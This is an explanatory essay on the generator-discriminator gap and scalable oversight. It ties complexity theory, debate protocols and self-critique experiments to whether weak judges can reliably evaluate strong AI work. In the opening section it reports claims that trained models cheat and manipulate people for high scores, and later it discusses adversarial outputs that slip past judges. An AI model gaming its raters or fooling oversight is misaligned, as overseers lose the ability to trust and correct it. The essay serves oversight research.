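# The generator-discriminator gap and whether interactive proofs and AI debate can amplify it

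## The problem of judging work one could not produce

The generator-discriminator gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and judging whether a given answer is good. The generator is the person, program or AI model that produces the answer, and the discriminator is whatever judges it. AI safety researchers study the gap because developers train AI models partly on people's judgements of the models' work, and a growing share of that work is too hard for those people to have done themselves. Many plans for supervising stronger models assume that judges will still be able to assess the models' work, because checking an answer often takes less time or skill than producing it.

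Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for a two-hundred-page supply contract and has an hour to rate the result. She can check that the price is right and the defined terms are consistent, but she may well miss that a definition on page 12, combined with a schedule on page 180, lets the supplier get out of the contract. A mathematician grading a long proof from a neighbouring field has much the same problem, because every line looks plausible and the one bad step could be anywhere.

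In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, people rate outputs and training adjusts the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. If the lawyer's rating reflects how good a contract looks after an hour of review, training pushes the model towards contracts that look good after an hour. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sought a better method than direct human judging because it can fail when a task is too complicated for a person to judge.

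Geoffrey Irving illustrated the mechanism with the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program trained against one opponent of fixed strength soon becomes a bad player, because it learns whatever beats that opponent and then loses to anyone strong. A rater of fixed skill plays the same role as the weak opponent. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argue that this is already happening. They say that current training produces models that cheat and even manipulate people to get high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said that the difficulty of the tasks AI can do keeps rising, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. He expected RLHF to start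 failing around the point where AI can do tasks too hard for people to reliably evaluate.

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines it as the problem of correctly rewarding intended behaviour even when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. The hope for solving it rests on an old idea in computer science, that it is "easier to verify a solution than to find one", as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras write in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

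The first question is how large the generator-discriminator gap is for the kinds of work people actually want from AI. The second, the question of amplification, is whether a protocol (a fixed set of rules for who says what to whom) can make a weak judge reliable on problems it could not handle alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) identifies an intuition shared by several otherwise different oversight proposals, that as AI improves, its help can strengthen the training signal from human judgement.

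"Could not produce" covers two different cases. A lawyer might know how to vet a contract but lack the months it would take, or she might not know how to vet it however long she had. The model in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) covers only a judge who has a full description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. The paper leaves open the case where the judge has no such description, which is the situation when we train an AI to do something nobody knows how to do.

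### Counting steps

Both questions are about difficulty, and computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics that measures it. The theory is attractive for oversight because a theorem about a weak checker and a strong generator can hold however strong the generator becomes, whereas experiments can only test models that exist.

The theory measures an algorithm by its running time: the number of steps it takes, as a function of the size n of its input. One example will serve from here on. Let x, y and z record whether a contract includes each of three optional guarantees, and suppose the client wants at least one of them, does not want all three, and will take the first and second only together. As a logical formula, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the client's wishes are:

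(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y)

Each bracket is a clause. An assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Setting x and y to true and z to false satisfies the formula, and anyone can confirm this by reading the four clauses.

Finding that assignment is also easy, because three variables have only eight possible assignments. With n variables there are 2ⁿ. Checking one assignment stays quick, because a formula whose clauses contain at most three variables each has at most on the order of n³ different clauses. The table compares the two rates of growth for a computer that takes a billion steps a second.

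| Variables (n) | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

An algorithm takes polynomial time if its running time grows like n raised to a fixed power, such as n³, where n is the size of the input, and exponential time if it grows like 2ⁿ. Complexity theorists treat polynomial time as "feasible" and exponential time as "infeasible", a convention with obvious exceptions. Aaronson (2017) concedes in *P =? NP*, a survey of the field's central open problem, that anyone would prefer an algorithm that takes 1.0000001ⁿ steps to one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ for any n that matters in practice. He defends the convention on the grounds that such algorithms are rare, and most of the polynomial algorithms people care about run in linear, quadratic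 or cubic time.

### P, NP and the difference between finding and checking

The class P contains every yes-or-no problem that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker M and a polynomial p such that the answer for input x is "yes" exactly when M accepts the pair (x, w) for some string w of length p(|x|), where |x| is the length of x. The string w is called a witness. For example, a satisfying assignment is a witness that a formula is satisfiable.

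Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the witness and work out the answer itself. Most computer scientists believe the converse is false, meaning that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If P equaled NP, finding a satisfying assignment would take at most polynomially more time than checking one. The exponential gap in the table is therefore a conjecture, though a very widely held one.

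Problems in NP have short, checkable proofs for "yes" answers, but not necessarily for "no" answers. Suppose the client adds that the second and third guarantees must also come together. Now all three variables have to be equal, which the first two clauses forbid, so the formula has no satisfying assignment. One could prove this to a sceptic by listing all eight assignments and showing that each fails. For a hundred variables, nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula, and the standard conjecture is that none exists. The problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs form the class coNP, and unsatisfiability is the typical example.

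The questions so far have been decision problems, which have a yes or no answer. A client who wants a contract has a search problem, because she needs the contract itself. For satisfiability, the two kinds of problem are about equally hard. Suppose the client has an oracle, a black box that tells in a single step whether any formula is satisfiable. She first asks whether her original formula has a satisfying assignment with x false, and the answer is yes. The answer is also yes with x and y both false. With all three variables false the answer is no, so z must be true, and she has a complete assignment after three questions. A formula with n variables takes n questions.

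A fast way to decide whether a solution exists does not always give a fast way to find one. A Nash equilibrium of a game is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nash proved that every game given as a table of payoffs has one, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. Yet Aaronson cites evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

### One formula for every checkable problem

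The procedure with the oracle is a reduction, a polynomial-time method for solving one problem using an oracle for another. If problem A reduces to problem B, then a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it.

It isn't obvious that there should be any such problems. The Cook–Levin theorem, from the early 1970s, established that satisfiability is one, even with at most three variables to a clause (a version known as 3SAT). The proof starts from an arbitrary polynomial-time checker and builds a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that does the same work. It then gives every gate a variable of its own and adds clauses that force the variable to equal the gate's output. For a gate that computes c as "a and b", these are

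(¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ ¬c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬c)

A last clause requires the final output to be true. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when some witness makes the checker accept.

If a lawyer could write down her standard for a good contract as a fast computer program, then finding a contract that meets it would be a satisfiability problem, like finding a proof of a given length or a workable airline timetable. But Aaronson says that P versus NP concerns only the kind of creativity whose results a program can quickly verify. The theory does not supply a program that recognises great plays or fair contracts.

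### The hardest input and the typical one

These classes describe the worst case. An algorithm solves satisfiability in polynomial time only if it is fast and correct on every formula. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some formulas, but those formulas may be rare or common in practice. Average-case complexity measures how an algorithm performs on inputs drawn at random from a specified distribution, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on average.

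People who solve scheduling problems for a living often get by with rules of thumb, but Aaronson gives two reasons not to dismiss worst-case hardness as a technicality. First, cryptography depends on problems that stay hard on random inputs, so at least some typical cases must be hard for it to be secure. Second, experience is a biased sample, because people don't attempt searches that look hopeless, such as a brute-force search for a billion-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Still, an exponential gap in the worst case does not by itself give the lawyer an exponential advantage on a given contract.

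For the judge, the worst case is more realistic than the average case. Training a model to earn high ratings is in effect a search for outputs that earn them, including outputs the judge wrongly rates highly. A judge who is right about 99 per cent of randomly chosen contracts may do far worse on the contracts this search finds.

### Beyond short witnesses

Some questions seem to have no short witness for either answer. Suppose two players take turns setting the variables of the client's formula, the first trying to make it true and the second trying to make it false. The first player sets x, the second sets y, and then the first sets z. The formula is satisfiable, but the second player can win by setting y to the opposite of x. Proving that a player can force a win in a longer game would generally require giving a reply to every possible line of play by the opponent, and the number of lines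 grows exponentially with the length of the game.

A computer with enough time can still work out which player can force a win using a modest amount of memory, since it can play out one line, note the result and reuse the space for the next. The class PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial memory, with no limit on time. It contains all of NP, though nobody has proved that it is larger than P. The game on formulas is complete for PSPACE in the same sense that 3SAT is complete for NP. Board games on boards of growing size are typically PSPACE-complete too, as long as a game must end within polynomially many moves.

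A game of Go is easier to judge at the end than in the middle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that verifying who has won a finished game is computationally easy, which gives a training process an exact signal without a human rater. Determining who can force a win from the middle of the game is a PSPACE problem. In Irving and colleagues' analogy, a polynomial-time judge who inspects an answer directly can handle problems in NP, while one who watches an optimal debate between two competing AI systems can handle all of PSPACE.

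No one has a program for deciding whether a contract term is fair, so theorists often model a person's judgement as an oracle, meaning that the protocol can include questions to her and has access to her answers but not to how she reaches them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that human judgement is noisy and expensive, so a useful model has to allow for random answers and count the questions. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted party tries to convince a weak checker by exchanging messages. According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the best-known theorems about such proofs do not carry over in general when the computation includes calls to an oracle.

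### Who is working on it

Two organisations have made this an explicit research programme. AISI's complexity-theory agenda covers when oversight protocols have desirable equilibria, when they are provably impossible and how large their errors can be. Alongside it is a grant fund of over £15 million, according to AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, had founded a non-profit called Sequent. It is now called Resolution and led by Irving. Its launch post lists scalable oversight, through complexity theory and experiments, among its research areas. Resolution hopes to prove that, under assumptions about the training process, certain training protocols converge to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour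 given enough training and data. It does not claim a proof for neural networks themselves. Resolution has a grant of $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as the largest AI safety grant the funder has made.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that one currently "absolutely cannot" write down a proof, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for a model with superintelligent heuristics. He has co-authored published theorems about several debate protocols, but those theorems rest on assumptions, and the AISI agenda describes all of the protocols as insufficient in at least some way.

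## What the gap is, and when checking is not easier

The size of the generator-discriminator gap depends on how we measure it. One measure compares the effort needed to produce a good answer with the effort needed to test one. Another holds effort fixed and compares how well a single model produces and tests answers. A task can show a large gap on one measure and a small gap on the other, and people who argue about whether checking is "easier" sometimes have different measures in mind.

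### A ratio of costs

Let R(x, y) be true when y is a good answer to the question x. In the contract example, x is the client's formula, y is an assignment of true or false to its variables, and R(x, y) is true when y satisfies every clause. The cost gap is the ratio

(cost of finding a y that makes R(x, y) true) / (cost of testing whether R(x, y) is true)

A ratio of 1 means there is no gap, and a ratio below 1 means the gap is reversed, so testing an answer takes more work than producing one. The work of testing can depend on y, so it will matter whether we count the worst possible y or only the answers a cooperative generator would send.

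Factoring a large number can be far harder than checking its factors. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes only one multiplication. By the method taught in school, that is about a million single-digit multiplications, which a computer can do in a split second.

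Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but checking that the site works is quick. The website example depends heavily on R, though. A few minutes of tapping on photos is enough if "works" means only that they load, but not if it also means that no attacker can read private messages.

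A single function can give a huge gap or none. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, scrambled string of fixed length. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, contrast computing a hash with inverting one. If the task is to compute a file's hash, the obvious way to check a proposed answer is to compute the hash and compare, so the ratio is about 1. If the task is to find a file with a given hash, checking a proposed file still takes one hash computation, but finding one takes on the order of 2²⁵⁶ computations if hashes are 256 bits long and trial and error is the best attack.

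If a question has exactly one right answer, as when computing a hash, a discriminator can repeat the generator's work and compare results, so checking an answer never has to take much more computation than producing one. The same is true of every yes-or-no question. A reversed gap can therefore occur only when a question has many right answers and the discriminator does not know which one the generator will pick.

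### A difference in accuracy

Nobody can count the steps it takes to summarise a story well, so for tasks like this, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well one model produces answers with how well it judges them. They trained the same model for both jobs so that neither was done by a stronger model. They credit Alex Gray with the name "generator-discriminator gap".

The paper's generator score, G, is the average quality of a single answer. For the discriminator score, D, the model produces N answers to the same question and the discriminator picks the one it rates highest. D is the quality of that pick. The accuracy gap is D − G. The main results use N = 2.

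One way to score quality is by win rate against the original answer, which fixes G at one half. On this scale D cannot exceed 1 − 1/(2N). With N = 2, a perfect discriminator picks the original half of the time, which counts as a draw, and a better answer the other half, which counts as a win, so its win rate is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75 per cent. The largest measurable gap with two samples is therefore 25 percentage points.

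Counting how often the discriminator is right can be misleading, because if nine answers in ten contain flaws, a discriminator that calls every answer flawed is right nine times in ten. Making it choose between answers to the same question removes that advantage. It also stops a discriminator from scoring well just by recognising which questions are hard. However, this measure is of little use for detecting reversed gaps. A discriminator that understands nothing picks at random, which leaves D equal to G, so D falls below G only if the discriminator does worse than chance.

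### Sensing a flaw and stating it

A discriminator only has to say yes or no to whether an answer is flawed, while a critic has to state the flaw in words that a person can check. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, an answer describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, but the king is a character in the video game Minecraft. A critic has to point out that the setting is a video game, which a reader who has the story can confirm at once.

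The critic's score, C, comes from the same contest among N answers, but the model writes a critique of each one. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the least serious flaw wins. The difference D − C measures how much the model can recognise but not articulate. Similarly, most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog.

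Saunders and colleagues expected D to be at least as high as G for many tasks, and at least as high as C, but they saw no fixed order between G and C. Someone may know how to smile for a camera but be unable to say why another person's smile looks false, but it is easier to criticise a bad plot than to write a good one. Their scoring gives the critic a small advantage over the discriminator, because the critic can raise a doubtful objection and let the person judge it, while the discriminator has to rely on its own verdict. C was higher than D on some simple tasks.

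The critic matters for training because people can learn from it. Suppose a security hole is common in software but no programmer knows about it. People will label code with the hole as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels will do the same. A critic trained to make objections that people can confirm might still find the hole, since a programmer could recognise it once it was pointed out. If a model can write good answers but cannot explain why worse ones are worse, people have no grounds for marking the worse answers down, and training favours answers that only look good.

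### Closing the gap by trying again

A simple argument relates accuracy to the amount of computation. Suppose a generator produces a good answer with probability p on each independent try, and the discriminator never makes a mistake. Rejection sampling means generating answers until one passes. The first k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the average number of tries until a success is 1/p.

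If p = 1/20, the generator alone is right 5 per cent of the time and the discriminator is always right. It takes only 20 tries on average to get a good answer, even though the gap looks very large. The probability of getting at least one good answer in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. This rises to 95 per cent with 59 tries and 99 per cent with 90. In general, about ln(1/δ)/p tries reduce the chance of failure to δ.

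If each try takes g units of compute and each test takes c, finding a good answer this way takes (g + c)/p on average. Finding a good answer therefore takes, on average, at most (1 + g/c)/p times as much compute as testing one. When a try and a test take the same amount of compute and p = 1/20, that is a factor of 40. Saunders and colleagues call the gap between generator and discriminator computational because a generator that can use the discriminator to test its answers can close the gap with enough tries.

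The bound also implies that the gap in computation between generating and checking can be exponential only if every generator that uses little computation has an exponentially small chance of success. For example, randomly guessing the only satisfying assignment of a hundred variables succeeds with probability p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A model that is right one time in twenty does not face an exponential gap.

The argument holds only if p is the chance of success on the particular question. A model that always solves 5 per cent of the questions and never solves the rest also scores 5 per cent on average, but trying again doesn't help it solve any more.

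The argument also needs a reliable test, and this is a more demanding condition than it looks. Suppose the test passes every good answer but also passes a fraction f of the bad ones. The share of passing answers that are good is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 1/20 and f = 5 per cent, only 51 per cent of the answers that pass are good. Allowing more tries does not raise that share, because the procedure stops at the first pass. If p falls to 1/1000, then even with f = 1 per cent, only 9 per cent of the answers that pass are good. So f has to be well below p, and the test must be more accurate when the task is harder for the generator.

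### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that it is not. His argument runs as follows.

1. People who think about P versus NP often come away with the intuition that checking is easier than producing.
2. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.
3. So the conjecture that P ≠ NP supports only a narrower claim: among problems where checking is easy, checking is easier than producing.
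4. Outside NP the order can reverse. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually halts, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

The last step rests on a classic proof. If such an algorithm existed, one could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite. The program would run forever if the algorithm's answer were "halts" and stop if it were "runs forever", so the answer would be wrong either way.

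A commenter replied that most people get the intuition from ordinary life, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and users can tell that software is useful without being able to write it.

The commenter then made the same point with sand piles instead of halting programs. Making a pile more than six inches tall is easy, since you can just make a twelve-inch one. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies is hard, because it takes very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". But a customer who receives the borderline pile can just ask for a taller one. Likewise, a customer who orders a program that halts can send it back if it halts only on finding a contradiction in arithmetic.

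Wentworth's discriminator must classify every possible program correctly, but the customer only needs a test that never passes a bad answer and passes at least one good answer that the generator can find. If she wants a program that halts, she can accept only programs with no loops or recursive calls. This test rejects many programs that do halt, but that doesn't matter because she needs only one.

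I think the customer wins here, at least on halting, but her gain is modest. She has removed the reversed gap without creating a large ordinary one, because a program without loops is about as easy to write as to check.

### Questions with no written standard

Some formal problems appear to lie outside NP, yet checking an answer is still no harder than producing one. An example is counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, such as the client's, which has two. For a formula with a hundred variables, nobody knows how to test a claimed count, without help, much faster than by counting. But there is only one right count, so a checker can always count and compare, which means the gap can shrink to nothing but cannot reverse.

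Most work that people delegate is not a formal problem. Wentworth (2024) writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that if he picked a household object at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find faults that he had missed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers do not notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI.

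One commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of someone choosing the best fridge by her own long-term values. She cannot write a program that tests whether a fridge is the best one, and she could not check a supposed proof either, because she does not understand her own values well enough to spot a false assumption about them. Another commenter objected that this is not an example of a problem outside NP, because complexity classes contain only formal problems and choosing a fridge is not one. That objection is correct, so neither side can use P ≠ NP or the halting problem to show how hard it is to judge a fridge.

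The household evidence is also weaker than it looks. A buyer who overlooks a fault in her keyboard shows that checking is hard, but building a better keyboard would hardly have been easier. Wentworth says the disagreement is over whether checking is generally easy, and attributes the view that it is to Paul Christiano. The reply *this is not a good characterization of Paul's views* disputes the attribution on the grounds that Christiano thinks it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. For oversight, though, checking must be accurate as well as easier, since a judge who finds checking a contract ten times easier than writing one may still get the verdict wrong.

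### Answers from an adversary

The customer with the sand can recognise a borderline pile, but an adversary would send her something that looks twelve inches tall and isn't. This was Wentworth's main answer to the sand example. He argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. A programmer can keep to techniques she understands, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever code she is given.

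Sometimes the customer can protect herself by asking the generator to show its work. Suppose she orders a large number that is the product of exactly two primes. The generator can make one by multiplying two primes, but if it sends only the number, no known method lets her check it quickly. If she also asks for the two primes, she can quickly confirm that both are prime and that their product is the number, so a dishonest generator can't fool her.

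The claim "This software has no security hole" is harder to check because, as with unsatisfiable formulas, nobody knows a general way to give a short, checkable proof of it. The commenter's solution was to rely a second time on checking being easier. Finding a hole may be very hard, but confirming a correct description of one is usually easy, so AI systems could search for holes and people could confirm what they find. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes the same point about bugs.

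Wentworth replied to the commenter that people would rarely notice counterexamples even if they were common, and cited the unreliability of juries. This is weak evidence, because juries can go wrong for many reasons besides failing to follow a valid argument. To address the worry about unnoticed counterexamples, the commenter suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and settling disputes about software by carrying out the attack. The commenter had also looked at some results from the underhanded C competition, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

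Confirming the holes that a critic reports does not show that none remain. Developers can fix each hole and ask the critic for another, but once the critic reports no more, trusting the software requires trusting that the critic was thorough and honest.

### Output that no feasible test can tell apart

Pseudorandom generators make the customer's problem harder. Each one stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no polynomial-size circuit can distinguish from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage. In a construction by Oded Goldreich, each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. One version computes each output bit from five seed bits as a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ (d ∧ e), where ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

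The output is nevertheless far from random. The generator can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ different strings from 100-bit seeds, but there are 2²⁰⁰ strings of 200 bits, so the chance that a truly random string is among its outputs is at most one in 2¹⁰⁰. A discriminator with unlimited time could detect the difference by trying every seed, but a feasible one cannot.

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn’t Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (2022) extends this result to neural networks. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce output that a discriminator cannot tell from real data. Assuming that pseudorandom generators of Goldreich's kind exist, the paper proves that for many kinds of target data, a small generator with a fixed number of layers can fool every polynomial-size discriminator whose output does not change too sharply with its input, even though the generator's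 output is far from the target distribution. Fooling the best feasible discriminator therefore doesn't guarantee that a generator has learned the target distribution.

The assumption is standard in cryptography but unproven. The researchers also trained a neural network to tell the output of Goldreich's construction from random strings, and the network failed. They acknowledge that this does not rule out a better discriminator.

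Here the customer cannot ask for something easier to check, as she could by asking for a taller pile, because no string is more obviously random than another. A critic could expose the fraud by naming the seed, and anyone could confirm it by running the generator. But a critic who could feasibly find seeds could also distinguish the output from random strings, which the assumption rules out. So Wentworth is right that reversed gaps exist, even for a customer who can reject whatever she likes. The result does not show how often similar cases arise in ordinary work.

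### Learning what counts as good

Judges often have to learn the standard from examples. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) compares learning to judge with learning to produce when the learner has examples but no program that recognises good work.

To learn to appreciate music, the learner receives pieces labelled by whether Alice likes them and must predict her verdict on new pieces with an error of at most ε. To learn to create music, it receives unlabelled pieces by Beethoven and must build a circuit that produces new pieces from a distribution within ε of the one his came from. In both cases, the learner must run in time polynomial in the size of the pieces and in 1/ε.

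Xiao proves that if learning to appreciate is hard, so is learning to create, by showing that a method for learning to create would give a method for learning to appreciate. The proof treats each label as part of the music. A learner that can create takes Alice's labelled pieces and builds a circuit that produces new labelled pieces. The ability to learn to create also makes it possible to run such circuits backwards. To label a given piece, one looks for random bits that make the circuit output that piece, then reads off the label that comes with it.

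The theorem covers learning to imitate or predict any reasonably small circuit, with examples from a source that such a circuit could simulate. It does not establish how much harder learning to create is than learning to appreciate, and both are hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. Under similar assumptions, Xiao constructs narrower classes of patterns for which the order reverses, so that learning to create is easy and learning to appreciate is hard. Xiao also describes an oracle that makes learning to create easy but leaves some functions hard to learn when the examples come from a source that no small circuit can simulate. Extending the theorem to such sources would therefore require a proof that does not relativise, meaning one that can fail when every party has access to the same oracle.

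### When the gap exists

The customer's test suggests a workable definition. She has an advantage over the generator if there is a test that passes no bad answers, passes at least one good answer, and takes much less work to run than any method of finding an answer that passes. In practice the test can pass some bad answers. The rejection-sampling calculation shows that the share of bad answers it passes must be much smaller than the share of the generator's answers that are good.

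Factoring meets all these conditions. Halting programs fail only the last one, because it is so easy to write a program that passes the no-loops test. The lawyer with an hour to review a supply contract has a quick test that good contracts pass, but contracts with a loophole on page 180 also pass it. In the fridge example, nobody can say how many bad answers a test lets through.

Checking also includes the work of devising the test. A comment under Wentworth's post describes a developer who outsources part of an app and receives a large block of code. Software tools can in principle prove that code meets a formal specification, but writing the specification is often as much work as writing the code. The work of writing down the rules of sudoku hardly matters because the same rules apply to every puzzle, but a client who wants one unusual contract has to do all the work of devising a test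 for that contract alone.

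## Why everyday gaps are far from exponential

A popular argument holds that finding an answer takes exponentially longer than checking one. Suppose a program tests a candidate answer in 10 seconds, and finding an answer that passes takes an hour. Each extra second of testing would, on this argument, double the search time. A more demanding test that takes 11 seconds would require a two-hour search, and one that takes 12 seconds would require four hours.

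By that rule, a one-minute test would mean a search of 2⁵⁰ hours, or about 130 billion years. Our lawyer needs an hour to review a supply contract, but drafting it took far less time than the rule implies.

The argument makes two mistakes. The first is to treat the running time of the test as the exponent. Trying every n-bit answer takes 2ⁿ tests, so the exponent is the length of the answer, and a slower test need not involve a longer answer. If the lawyer also checks the spelling, her review takes longer but the drafting hardly changes. The second and more serious mistake is to assume that nothing beats brute force. The number of tests needed is at most 2ⁿ, but it is much harder to show that no other method does better.

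### What NP-completeness gives

If P ≠ NP, every algorithm for 3SAT has a superpolynomial worst-case running time, meaning that no polynomial bounds it. But many superpolynomial running times are far smaller than 2ⁿ. The table compares four of them, again for a computer that takes a billion steps a second.

| Growth rate | Steps at n = 100 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2^√n | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| (4/3)ⁿ | 3 × 10¹² | 52 minutes |
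| n^(log₂ n) | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 hours |
| 2ⁿ | 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The second row describes a real algorithm. As Aaronson recounts, Schöning showed in 1999 that a randomised algorithm can solve 3SAT in about (4/3)ⁿ steps. So a formula with 100 variables takes about an hour even in the worst case, if we ignore polynomial factors.

P ≠ NP is therefore not enough for an exponential gap, which requires a stronger conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH states that every deterministic algorithm for 3SAT takes at least on the order of cⁿ steps for some constant c greater than 1. Aaronson says there is no consensus that ETH is true, even among people who take P ≠ NP for granted. ETH also doesn't specify how large c is. If c were 1.001, cⁿ would still be less than 3 at n = 1,000.

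Factoring is the usual example of a huge gap, but the gap is not known to be exponential. The best known method is conjectured to factor an n-digit number in roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Factoring is also probably not NP-complete. As a yes-or-no problem, it asks whether a number has a prime factor below some limit, and the number's prime factorisation proves the answer either way. If this problem were NP-complete, NP would therefore equal coNP, which is widely doubted.

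ETH, like P ≠ NP, concerns only the worst case.

### Formulas from industry

Engineers routinely solve large satisfiability problems. To look for a fault in a chip design, they write "some input makes this circuit give the wrong output" as a formula and run a program called a SAT solver on it. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) mentions that solvers helped validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. Solvers can handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses, according to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021).

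Modern solvers set variables one at a time and learn from dead ends. In the client's original formula, suppose the solver sets x and z to false. That breaks no clause yet, but (x ∨ ¬y) now requires y to be false and (x ∨ y ∨ z) requires it to be true. The solver adds the clause (x ∨ z) and never tries that combination again. In a formula with 100 variables, a two-variable clause like this rules out a quarter of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

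Industrial formulas are not average ones, so solvers' success on them doesn't show that NP-complete problems are easy on average. According to the 2012 survey, the same solvers need exponential time on random formulas. Aaronson adds that the difficulty of random 3SAT depends heavily on the number of clauses. Almost every formula is satisfiable when there are few clauses and almost none is when there are many, and the hard formulas cluster around 4.27 clauses per variable. One specialised algorithm works well on random 3SAT even very close to that ratio, but fails badly on random formulas with four variables per clause.

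So industrial formulas must have some special structure, but nobody has established what it is. One candidate is community structure, in which the variables fall into groups and most clauses connect variables within a group. Industrial formulas tend to have it, and solvers tend to be faster on formulas that have more of it. However, Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, proved that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure, for a wide class of measures of that structure. After more than two decades of such attempts, the 2021 paper still reports no adequate mathematical description of practical formulas. There is thus good evidence that everyday instances are easier than the worst ones, but no theorem that explains why.

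Theorists have not settled how worst-case and average-case hardness are related in general. No one has ruled out that NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every distribution that a fast program can sample from. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger class whose questions may alternate between "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times. Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then every one has a worst-case algorithm that takes 2^O(n/log n) steps, only slightly better than exponential. Goldberg and colleagues reduce the remaining step, from this bound to polynomial time, to a question about estimating the lengths of short programs, and they prove that no relativising argument can answer it.

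Hirahara's theorem implies that if some problem in the hierarchy takes exponential time, then that problem or another in the hierarchy is hard on some distribution that a fast program can sample. But the instances drawn from that distribution might look nothing like chip designs or contracts.

Many everyday requests are also easier because they have many good answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that generating gets easier as the share of correct answers rises. If a formula with 100 variables has one satisfying assignment, random guessing has almost no chance of finding it, but if it has 2⁹⁰, guessing takes only about a thousand tries. For a contract, the relevant share is the fraction of good contracts among the drafts the generator would actually write, which can't be determined from the client's request.

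### Gaps inside P

Many useful problems can be solved in polynomial time, so finding a solution takes at most polynomially longer than checking one.

Take two square tables of numbers, A and B, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each. Their product is another such table, and each of its million entries is a sum of 1,000 products, so computing it by the school method takes 10⁹ multiplications. To check a claimed product C, one can use a test devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds:

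1. Pick a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones.
2. Compute Br, then multiply the result by A.
3. Compute Cr and compare the two lists.

Multiplying a table by a list takes a million multiplications, and the test does this three times, so it takes about 3 million.

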